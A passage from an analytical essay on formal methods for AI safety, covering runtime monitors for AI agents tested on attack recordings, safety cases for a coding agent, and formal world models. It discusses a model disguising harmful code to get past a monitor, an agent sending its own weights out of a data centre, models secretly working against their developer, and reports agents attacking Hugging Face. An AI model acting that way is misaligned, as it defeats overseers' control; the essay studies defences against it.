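A specification can also reveal mistakes before there is any code to test. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how Amazon's engineers specified their designs in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language. A model checker then tried every possible order of events in a small version of each design, including crashes and network errors. The engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems by 2015, and newcomers got useful results in two to three weeks.

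A 939-line specification for the database service DynamoDB helped an engineer find three bugs. One could lose customers' data, but only after at least 35 steps, and it had gone undetected through design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing. Another engineer specified an algorithm with a bug that had taken months of testing to find. The model checker found it in seconds, then showed that the team's planned fix didn't work.

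The same engineer's next specification uncovered no bugs, but it revealed several ambiguities in the algorithm's documentation that could have led two careful readers to build different things. The file-sending rule raises similar questions, such as whether correcting a typo cancels an approval. The legal department might say yes and the sales team no, and they may not notice the disagreement until someone has to write the formula.

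Newcombe and colleagues had promoted TLA+ inside Amazon, and they don't compare it with spending the same weeks on more testing. But as with Static Driver Verifier, other checks had already missed several of the bugs. In a later account of Amazon's work, Brooker and Desai still credit TLA+ with catching subtle bugs early in development.

The method also has limits. Engineers often ask how they can know that the code matches the verified design, and Newcombe and colleagues answer that they can't. The team also found no feasible way to predict when a brief slowdown would get worse because customers' computers repeated their requests and added to the load.

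### Monitors for AI agents

Researchers have recently built many systems for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run. *VIGIL* (2026), for example, uses an SMT solver to check the record of a run against rules such as "this action only after that check". In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule is triggered before any bank transfer and, if the recipient is not a family member, requires the user's confirmation.

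Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on a robot agent given household tasks, some of them dangerous, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. The rules reduced this to zero and lowered the share of safe tasks it completed only slightly, from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking the rules took one to three milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test benchmark, and a robot in a real kitchen would meet hazards that no rule mentions.

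*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports even better results for a system called Agent-C, with perfect compliance and no harm on several benchmarks. Again, the value of compliance depends on how good the rules are.

The results are much weaker when the rules are general and the records are incomplete. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five rules that, like the first file-sending rule, require earlier approval for a risky type of action, such as deleting or paying. They applied a monitor to recordings of agents under attack. It flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks in a collection called AgentDojo, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs (36 out of 123). They consider this good enough for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

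Much of the problem was that AgentDojo contains no approvals. The user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so the monitor flagged every action that looked risky. Kekatos and colleagues also examined a collection of runs in which users take part throughout. In 52.5 per cent of those runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. The same rules would probably raise fewer false alarms there, but that collection has no attacks to test them on.

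A more specific rule helped even without approvals. For bank transfers, it required the recipient to appear already in the account's records. It flagged fewer successful attacks (70.0 per cent, down from 79.2), but false alarms fell from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs. That test had only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 from many models the rule removed 75 false alarms. The rule works only if attackers can't tamper with the records the monitor relies on.

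### From wishes to specifications

Someone still has to write a specification that matches what the user wants. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or drop every number that appears more than once (1, 3, 4). An AI will usually pick one without asking, and its code will look right either way.

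AI can also draft the specification, but the published results are mixed. Lahiri reports that AI-written postconditions, statements that must be true of a program's output, caught one in eight of a large set of real bugs from Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed.

Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules for their agents. The rules caught 87 per cent of risky code and prevented five of eight traffic violations. For the household robot, the researchers report that the rules blocked 95.56 per cent of hazards. They give the same figure for precision (the share of blocked tasks that were hazardous) but put recall at 70.96 per cent. Recall normally means the share of hazards caught, so these figures are hard to reconcile.

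Some rules were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files named in the examples, while another was too broad and banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Newer models probably do better, as the work on the incubator specifications suggests, but none of these figures is a general error rate for AI-written specifications.

Users can often settle an ambiguity without reading any formulas. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they differ and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent, though only on small benchmark problems. Similarly, for the file-sending rule, a tool could show a manager the sequence "approve A, edit A, send A" and ask whether the agent should be allowed to do that.

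### Testing the specification

A specification can be wrong by rejecting correct behaviour, as the ban on pouring does, or by accepting incorrect behaviour. Testers can check for the first error with examples of correct behaviour, which the specification should accept, and for the second with deliberately broken examples, which it should reject.

Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

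Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so the correct result is 2, 3. The specification accepts this, as it should. We can then try four wrong results:

- 2, 3, 5: rejected, because 5 isn't in both lists.
- 2, 2, 3: rejected, because 2 is repeated.
- 2: accepted, although 3 is missing.
- The empty list: accepted, although both numbers are missing.

The specification catches only two of the four errors. It catches all four if we also require the result to contain every element that is in both lists. Automated checks of this kind found the flaw that the experts had missed.

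The same method works for the file-sending rule. An engineer could write one broken agent that never asks for approval, another that gets approval for file A and sends file B, and a third that edits a file after approval. The first version of the rule would catch only the first two.

The engineer should also break the rule on purpose in the real system and check that the monitor detects it. If the agent's email tool records its actions as "upload" and the rule only mentions "send", the monitor will miss every file the agent emails out. Kekatos and colleagues had a similar problem with another collection of 483 attacks, 136 of which ended in an action outside their five categories.

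These tests cover only the failures the tester thinks of. For example, a tester who never imagines an agent pasting a database into an email won't write a broken agent that does it.

### Deception and harm

Access, data flow and resource use are fairly easy to specify because a computer can record who opened a file, where a message went and how many hours of computing an agent used. Some limits need a richer notation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that basic temporal logic can't express a maximum rate of false alarms over a period, but that other formal languages can.

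Deception and harm to a person are much harder to specify, and a richer notation wouldn't be enough. Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener will conclude, and neither appears in a log. Kekatos and colleagues tested their rules on a collection of unsafe agent behaviour in which most of the harm was in the text itself, such as misinformation or dangerous advice. The monitor flagged only 23.6 per cent of the unsafe cases and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones.

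Engineers can still specify small parts of the problem. For example, they could forbid a coding agent to report that its tests passed unless the log shows that they did. They could also write a rule that relies on another AI model to label text as harmful, but the rule would be no more reliable than that model.

### Who deserves the credit

A sceptic could object that all of this is ordinary software engineering and owes little to provable AI safety research. The history mostly supports this objection. Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs in 1977, and QuickCheck, the best-known tool for random testing of properties, dates from 2000. Amazon's engineers started using TLA+ in 2011, thirteen years before Dalrymple and colleagues coined the term "guaranteed safe AI". The monitor that Kekatos and colleagues used also dates from 2011.

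Much of the new work on agents comes from software engineering too. *Agents as Software* (2026) treats agents as programs whose behaviour is only partly specified, and proposes an agenda for programming-language research. Companies that sell agents also have commercial reasons to stop them from leaking customer data. A grant for another general-purpose rule language would therefore probably fund work that would mostly happen anyway.

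Safety funders have a better case for funding work that has no obvious buyer. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA already pays for tools that help people write and audit specifications. Funders could also pay for shared rules that regulators might accept as evidence, or for better test data. Kekatos and colleagues want a collection of recorded attacks in which users can approve or refuse what the agent proposes, with times and approvals in the log. Researchers could use it to test how well rules like the file-sending one work, but a company has little reason to build it for its competitors.

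## Placing proven claims inside an informal safety case

To argue that the whole agent is safe to use, a developer needs many kinds of evidence besides a monitor that enforces the file-sending rule, and most of that other evidence isn't mathematical. Engineers in several dangerous industries combine such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

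### A safety case for a coding agent

A safety case breaks a top claim into subclaims until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence such as a test report, an audit or a proof. Each step also needs an argument that the subclaims together establish the claim above them.

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use an AI agent that writes and runs code. Its top claim is that using the agent for the next six months is very unlikely to cause serious harm. It offers five subclaims:

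| Subclaim | Can anyone prove it? | Other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process can reach only the files and connections on a list | Yes | A check that the list is right |
| Nobody can read the model's weights without a valid key | Yes | An audit of who holds keys |
| The monitor checks every piece of the agent's code before it runs | Yes | A search for other ways to run code |
| The monitor catches nearly all harmful code | No | Tests on examples of harmful code |
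| The model doesn't deliberately disguise harmful code | No | Tests of the model, its training history and expert judgement |

The first three subclaims are about ordinary programs. The third has the same form as the file-sending rule, with "run" replacing "send" and "check" replacing "approve". The fourth can't be a theorem because nobody has a mathematical definition of harmful code. The company needs the fifth because a model that hid its intentions could get past a monitor that did well in tests.

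This division matches *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists AI-written code, the software around a model and containment measures as candidates for proof. Its contributors did not think current methods could give strong assurances about how a frontier model behaves.

Whether the five subclaims are enough to establish the top claim is also a matter of judgement. For example, none of them rules out the agent persuading an engineer to type a harmful command on another computer. The company would need a sixth subclaim to cover this, and it could prove the first three without noticing that the sixth was missing.

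### How aviation gives credit for a proof

Aviation regulators already accept proofs alongside tests and reviews. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, has 71 objectives, 43 of them about verification, according to the testing company Rapita Systems. Fewer apply to software whose failure would be less serious. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333, December 2011) explains how the objectives change for a developer who uses proofs. The European regulator, EASA, recognises the supplement in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

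A proof earns "credit" when the regulator accepts it as meeting an objective that would otherwise need testing or review. Suppose a function must never turn the rudder more than 30 degrees. Engineers would normally test it on selected inputs, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. A proof can replace those tests. Measuring test coverage then no longer makes sense, so the developer instead has to show that the requirements are complete and that the code does only what they call for. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, described the standard proofs had to meet as "at least as good as" the conventional approach.

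To receive this credit, the developer must justify the soundness of the method and every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of inputs the function will receive. A proof about source code counts towards the compiled program only if the developer shows that the property survives compilation. This is difficult enough that FAS, a joint industry forum, issued separate guidance nine years later, *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020). The developer must also still run tests on the actual flight computer, since a proof that relies on a description of a chip can't reveal errors in that description.

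The rules alone didn't make proofs easy to use. NASA expected developers and regulators to need more help than the supplement gave them, so in 2012 it awarded Boeing and Rockwell Collins the contract that led to *DO-333 Case Studies*.

Frontier AI has no equivalent standard. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that without one, AI developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was working towards best practice that could inform standards, and was not trying to impose requirements. For now, the readers of an AI safety case decide how much weight to give a proof in it.

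### Published safety cases for AI

The formal parts of published AI safety cases are mostly logic and probability, with few proofs about software. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote a template for arguing that a model can't help much with cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues reworked part of it so that the top claim follows logically if every subclaim is true. One subclaim is that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The logic doesn't establish whether that is true, so people still have to judge it.

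Proponents don't expect to prove the top claim. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the traditional safety field, criticise much of this work for starting too late. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe to release, while aircraft engineers build the safety case from the start of development. Starting late also makes proofs harder, as Amazon found with its old hypervisor.

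In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The proposed requirement falls short of a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

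*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a process in which a colleague writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

This last rule would be easy to specify and probably to prove. So would a rule that nobody can alter the records of what agents did. OpenAI proposes to check its containment by repeatedly attacking it. A proof could supplement these attacks, but the company wouldn't want to depend on a proof alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases, and that the July attack on Hugging Face by its own agents showed why developers shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

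The claims that matter most to OpenAI are much further from proof. It has given Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, access to study whether its models could secretly work against it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
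- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

All four depend on tests, records and judgement.

### How much one proof adds

Suppose the company is 95 per cent confident in each of its five subclaims about the coding agent, and that they are independent. The top claim needs all five, so the company's confidence in it should be

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If the company proves the first subclaim to near certainty, its overall confidence rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. Now suppose it is only 60 per cent confident that the model doesn't disguise harmful code. The proof then raises overall confidence from about 49 to 51 per cent, a gain of less than 3 points. Better evidence about the model could instead raise the 60 per cent to 80, which would add 16 points.

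| Confidence in the other four subclaims | Overall before the proof | Overall after | Share of doubt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% in each | 91% | 96% | 55% |
| 95% in each | 77% | 81% | 18% |
| 95% in three, 60% in one | 49% | 51% | 5% |

The same proof removes more than half the doubt from a strong safety case but only a twentieth of it from a weak one. That is discouraging for anyone funding proofs today, because claims about what models intend are weak. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

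High overall confidence is harder still to reach in larger cases. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment with only seven components needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall. A proof might give that much confidence in a well-understood piece of code, but a forecast of what attackers will do next year probably can't.

Subclaims are often dependent, which changes the calculation. Whatever the dependence, overall confidence is at least one minus the sum of the doubts:

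$$1 - 5 \times 0.05 = 0.75$$

Overall confidence is at this minimum of 75 per cent if no two subclaims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues say that the doubts add up exactly when they are independent, but independent doubts can overlap. Overall confidence is at its maximum of 95 per cent if all five subclaims can only be false together, because of one hidden mistake. Proving one subclaim raises the minimum to 80 per cent and leaves the maximum at 95, so a proof could add as much as 5 points or nothing.

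Common causes made the layered defences around a power grid less reliable, because harm required every layer to fail. This safety case fails if any subclaim is false, so with the same five figures, it is more likely to hold if the subclaims tend to be false together than if they tend to be false in different situations.

A proof can add far more if it makes a doubtful subclaim unnecessary. Take the narrower claim that the agent won't send its own weights out of the data centre. This holds if the model never tries, or if the network gateway would stop it. With 60 per cent confidence in the first and 95 per cent in the second, and independence, the overall figure is

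$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.98$$

If a proof, along with checks of its assumptions, raises confidence in the gateway to 99.9 per cent, overall doubt falls from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent. Even if the gateway failed only when the model tried to get past it, overall confidence would still be 99.9 per cent, so the company would hardly need to know what the model intends.

This works only for harms that a simple barrier can block. The coding agent's job is to send code out of its sandbox, so the company still has to judge whether that code is harmful. A funder choosing between proofs for safety cases should prefer those that replace a doubtful claim about the model, since a proof that strengthens only one of several weak claims adds little.

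### When a proof makes people too confident

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. An official inquiry found that the case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what the people who wrote them already believe.

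The Nimrod's safety case misled people without a proof, and a proof could make the problem worse. Suppose the company's board will approve the coding agent only if the board is at least 90 per cent confident in the top claim. Without the proof, the board would calculate its confidence at 77 per cent and refuse. With the proof, the figure should be 81 per cent, but the mathematics impresses the board so much that it feels 90 per cent sure and approves the agent. The proof is correct but has led to a bad decision, which counts towards h, the harm term in the earlier formula for the value of research.

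Westover expects something similar of AI safety cases in general. In Westover's view, their judgements will be confusing and disputed, companies will be under pressure to continue, and the result could be a "stamp of approval" for dangerous models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, also thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning, and would prefer that developers focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

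These are arguments, and the size of the effect is unknown. A funder could measure it cheaply by giving two groups of reviewers the same safety case, except that one version supports a minor subclaim with a proof and the other supports it with ordinary tests. The funder would then compare how confident each group was in the top claim.

OpenAI's dissent reports are one possible remedy, but a colleague of the people who wrote the safety case may not be independent enough. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving critics from outside the developer the explicit job of finding flaws. Their checklist of possible doubts includes whether a key word changes meaning partway through the argument. Checking for this would catch a safety case that proves a program "secure" in one narrow sense and then treats the whole system as secure.

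### Listing the assumptions and checking the build

A proof is more useful, though it looks less impressive, when the safety case lists its assumptions as separate claims. Suppose the proof about the agent's sandbox assumes that the hardware confines the GPU to its own memory and that the list of permitted files is correct. If the company is 98 per cent confident in the first assumption and 97 per cent in the second, and the two are independent, it should be about 95 per cent confident in the sandbox subclaim, even though the proof is almost certainly correct. An engineer may be able to check both assumptions in an afternoon.

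Some assumptions are much harder to specify. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system and state the conditions in which it will operate. The boundary for the sandbox might be one computer, but it is unclear whether the boundary for the whole agent should include the websites it reads or the engineers it might persuade. Long argues that for advanced AI, such choices quickly raise unsolved scientific questions.

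A proof may also apply to a different version of the program from the one in use. Suppose the company proves on Monday that the monitor checks all code before it runs. On Tuesday an engineer adds a shortcut that lets urgent fixes skip the monitor. The theorem about Monday's version is still true, but the third subclaim is now false. This could happen often, because engineers have to rewrite proofs when they update software (*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, 2025).

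The company can tie the proof to the program it actually runs:

1. The build server checks the proof against the exact source code and settings, then compiles them.
2. If the proof passes, the server signs a hash of the result, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed a single character.
3. The production machines refuse to run anything without a signed hash.

Tuesday's shortcut would make the proof fail, so the new version wouldn't be signed or run. The engineer could still cheat by weakening the specification until the proof passed, so someone else should have to approve changes to the specification. The compiler also remains in the trusted computing base unless the company has verified it or proved that the compiled code has the property.

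Software companies already sign their programs, and aviation developers keep strict records of which version each piece of evidence covers. That is reasonable evidence that the method is practical, but not that it prevents mistakes in AI systems, where the software changes far more often. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that an outside party such as a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question. She suggests building on fields such as supply-chain security and confidential computing, but says that adapting them will take more work.

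If the company replaces the model but keeps the same sandbox, storage and monitor, its first three subclaims still hold, because their proofs are about the surrounding software and don't depend on the model. The company has to test the monitor again on the new model's code, and reassess whether that model disguises harmful code, before relying on the other two subclaims.

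## Using formal world models as scientific tools

The sandbox and monitor in that safety case are programs that engineers wrote and can read. A world model often has to describe things that nobody designed, such as a disease or the weather. Scientists were modelling diseases and weather long before anyone worked on AI safety, so better modelling methods could help them even if no AI system ever acted on the results.

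### What a guarantee needs from a model

A guarantee has to cover every course of events that the evidence allows, whereas each run of an ordinary simulation shows only one. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a world model's assumptions, and the conditions under which they stop applying, to be explicit so that people can audit the model or monitor it while the AI system runs.

They also want it to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. With Bayesian uncertainty, people can give odds, such as the chance that a patient with a familiar disease will need a hospital bed. With Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people have no good basis for odds, as with the spread of a new virus.

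Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A neural network that simulates the world but that nobody can interpret is at level 1. Level 3 requires models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Physics alone wouldn't answer every question, since whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, also depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to get from data.

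### An epidemic with an uncertain transmission rate

Suppose a new virus infects ten people in a town of 100,000. People stay infectious for five days on average. While almost everyone is susceptible, each infectious person infects between 0.24 and 0.30 others a day. Nobody knows where in that range the true rate lies, and it may change from day to day.

Let S be the share of the town that is still susceptible, I the share that is infectious, and β(t) the transmission rate on day t. The standard model is

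$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta(t)\,S\,I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta(t)\,S\,I - 0.2\,I, \qquad 0.24 \le \beta(t) \le 0.30$$

Let z be the share of the town that ever catches the virus. Dividing the first equation by S and adding up over the whole epidemic shows that S shrinks by a factor of e to the power of minus the total of β(t) × I. Everyone who catches the virus is infectious for five days on average, so the total of I is 5z. The total of β(t) × I must then lie between 0.24 × 5z and 0.30 × 5z, or 1.2z and 1.5z. Since S starts at 0.9999 and ends at 1 − z,

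$$0.9999\,e^{-1.5z} \;\le\; 1 - z \;\le\; 0.9999\,e^{-1.2z}$$

Solving this gives a z between 0.314 and 0.583, so between 31,400 and 58,300 people will catch the virus.

We can now add a risk with known odds. If each infected person independently has a 1 per cent chance of needing hospital, the town should expect at most 583 admissions. The chance of more than 650 is below 1 per cent, however the transmission rate varies within its range. A planner who simulated only the middle rate, 0.27, would expect about 469.

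An epidemiologist could get the same two case numbers by running an ordinary simulation at 0.24 and at 0.30. The derivation also shows that no rate in between, even one that swings up and down every day, can give a worse result. That is easy to guess here, but in a large model the worst case may not be at either end of a range.

As with the water tank, the bound holds only if its assumptions are true, including that people mix evenly and that no festival pushes the rate above 0.30. If the rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the bounds would be about 20 and 94,000 cases, which are too far apart for planning.

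### Gluing models together

Several specialists often contribute to a large epidemic model and must combine their parts without introducing mistakes. AlgebraicJulia, a family of software packages for doing this, is based on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine. According to *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025), James Fairbanks and Evan Patterson were developing one of these packages, Catlab, when the Covid pandemic began. *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (2022) introduced another, StockFlow, for the diagrams many epidemiologists use. In these diagrams, boxes (stocks) represent groups of people, and arrows (flows) represent their movement between groups.

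*Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) joins an infection model to a vaccination model. The user tells the software that the stock of susceptible people and the total population N are the same in both models. The software then merges the diagrams and works out the equations, in which each stock changes by its inflows minus its outflows.

Someone combining the models by hand could easily forget to count vaccinated people in N. If half the town were vaccinated, the model would divide by 50,000 instead of 100,000, and the simulated virus would spread twice as fast. Merging the two N's prevents this mistake, provided the vaccination model's N includes vaccinated people. The software can't check whether the two teams meant the same thing by "susceptible".

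StockFlow can also split every group in a model by age or region without a rewrite, or treat the same diagram as a random process instead of a set of equations. *Operadic Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2021) uses another AlgebraicJulia package to link epidemic models of several cities, then adds quarantine to each city's model without changing the links between cities.

CatColab brings this kind of modelling to a web browser, where several people can edit a model at once. The Topos Institute announced the first version in October 2024 (*Introducing CatColab*, 2024), and ARIA supports the project. CatColab could not join stock-and-flow diagrams by their shared stocks until June 2026, four years after StockFlow was introduced (Topos Institute, *CatColab v0.6*, 2026). In July 2026, Cuffaro was still discussing how to connect it to a physics simulator (*More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying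 Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, 2026).

Ink & Switch's *changing the frame*, an essay from the CatColab project, applies similar ideas to US flight data. Three tables list tickets, directions of travel and individual flights. Each flight belongs to a direction and each direction to a ticket, so the ticket reached through a flight's direction should match the one named in the flight's own record. A language model suggested many rules like this, and an ordinary program checked them against the data and found that many, but not all, held. A database programmer could check the flight rule with a short query, so the example is stronger evidence that a language model can safely propose rules than that checking them requires category theory.

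### Solvers and certificates

Ordinary software solves a model's equations approximately, in small steps, and the errors can build up. A verified solver instead returns a range that provably contains the exact solution.

The best-known result of this kind concerns a simplified weather model that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. In computer plots, its solutions appeared to trace a butterfly shape forever without repeating, but ordinary simulations couldn't prove this because small errors grow too quickly in the model. Warwick Tucker proved it in 1999 with a program that tracked ranges of possible values. In 2018 Fabian Immler confirmed the numerical part of Tucker's proof with a solver that he had verified in the proof assistant Isabelle. Lorenz's model has only three variables, and the ranges tend to widen quickly in large or chaotic systems, so the method is a long way from handling a full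 climate model.

A certificate can sometimes establish a property without solving the equations at all. Suppose a room is x degrees too warm and its heater is running y units above its normal setting. The heat leaks away, and the thermostat turns the heater down when the room is too warm:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x - y$$

To show that the room settles at the right temperature, take V = x² + y², which is zero only when both errors are zero. Its rate of change is

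$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2x(-x+y) + 2y(-x-y) = -2x^2 - 2y^2$$

This is negative unless both errors are zero, so V keeps shrinking and the room settles. A function like V is called a Lyapunov function. Checking this one took a line of algebra, but finding one for a power grid run by a neural network might be hopeless by hand. Ammann wants AI to search for such functions and a small trusted program to check them. In 2020 Alessandro Abate and colleagues trained neural networks to act as Lyapunov functions in this way. An SMT solver looked for states where the function failed, and the network trained on those failures until the solver proved that none were left.

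Certificates for separate parts can also be combined. Suppose the earlier water tank drains into a second one, which is safe as long as no more than 2 litres a second flow in. The first tank releases at most 1 litre a second, so we know the second is safe without analysing the two together. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) work out the mathematics for doing this with Lyapunov functions, but leave practical software to future work.

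### Rigour or data

All the case studies of AlgebraicJulia and CatColab above come from people who helped to build the tools, and there is little evidence that other scientists have adopted them. Li and colleagues argue mainly from worked examples. They accept that modellers can already combine models by hand in existing software, but say that the lack of formal rules makes the result harder to reason about and check. It would be more convincing to time modellers as they merge the same two models in StockFlow and in a standard package such as Vensim, and to count their mistakes.

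Some of CatColab's benefits may also have little to do with its mathematics. In *Web-based collaborative model development in interdisciplinary consortia*, van Aalst, Lahlou and colleagues (2026) draw on two case studies to argue that web-based tools can help modellers and experimentalists work together. A simpler shared editor might help them just as well.

Learning the formalism is less of a barrier than it looks. A user who only wants to connect boxes and arrows doesn't need to know what Capucci and Myers mean by "symmetric monoidal double categories", and Li and colleagues say that much of their software requires no category theory. The loss of freedom is probably the bigger barrier. Ink & Switch suggests in an essay that people like spreadsheets and general programming languages because they can nearly always find some way to proceed, while a strict tool may not let them express what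 they want.

A sceptic would say that formal models address the wrong problem, because science usually lacks data and theory rather than formal rigour. The epidemic example supports this objection. Its range of 26,900 cases comes entirely from uncertainty about the transmission rate, which mathematics cannot reduce. If contact tracing showed that the rate was between 0.26 and 0.28, the range would shrink to about 8,800 cases.

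CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, influenced Britain's first lockdown. Critics attacked its code as unreadable, but an independent check reproduced its main results. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues found a more serious problem. The model's predictions were highly sensitive to 19 of its 940 parameters, and could magnify uncertainty about them by up to 300 per cent. The model also fitted the observed data poorly, and the uncertainty in the parameters was not enough to explain this.

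A model with 940 parameters is very hard to audit or combine with another. *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (2022) argues that low-level code hides the structure scientists use to discuss and validate their models. If that structure were visible, outsiders could find a doubtful assumption and replace one part without rebuilding the rest. Ammann's aims for scientific modelling are similarly modest, and include checking whether a model is consistent when nobody can prove it correct.

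On this evidence, the sceptic is right about most science. The tools are most likely to be useful for large models that several teams maintain and officials rely on, where mistakes in combining the parts are likely and serious. Such models make up a fairly small share of science, and even for them the benefit is reasonable to expect but still mostly undemonstrated.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 GS AI paper, is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that would propose theories as well as check them. It is meant to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety.

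Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write. Scientist AI would try to explain most of it instead. Suppose a paper claims that a drug halves deaths from the new virus. The training data would record only that the paper makes this claim. The system would have to consider possible explanations for the claim, such as that the drug does halve deaths, or that a small sample gave a good result by chance. A doctor could then ask how likely the drug is to work, get an estimate rather than an imitation of what people write about it, and see the explanations behind the answer.

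The training must never reward the system for what happens in the world as a result of its answers. Otherwise, it might learn to give answers that bring about outcomes it prefers. A separate guardrail withholds any answer that the system itself predicts is too likely to cause harm. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a system that is dangerous despite the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

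R comes from grouping all possible systems by how well they would score in training. It is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers are invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers about safety, and that C is small because nothing in the training favours such answers. Both claims are plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove them. The design also relies on software that separates claims from facts, and the paper lists requirements for this software but gives no algorithm. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

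Scientist AI would also assign a probability to every possible transmission rate, rather than give the kind of bound that the epidemic model does. If its data contained no sign of some danger, its answers could miss that danger.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers at the launch, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported $40 million in November 2026. LawZero plans to demonstrate the method on a small scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a system as large as the leading models. Bengio thinks a guardrail needs that scale because it must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors.

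A smaller Scientist AI might be useful as a scientific tool even if it could never contain a powerful agent. For example, it might help a doctor judge a drug trial, as long as its probabilities were more reliable than those of an ordinary language model. LawZero could compare the two by asking both about experiments whose results haven't been published yet.

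## How the Safeguarded AI programme changed its aim

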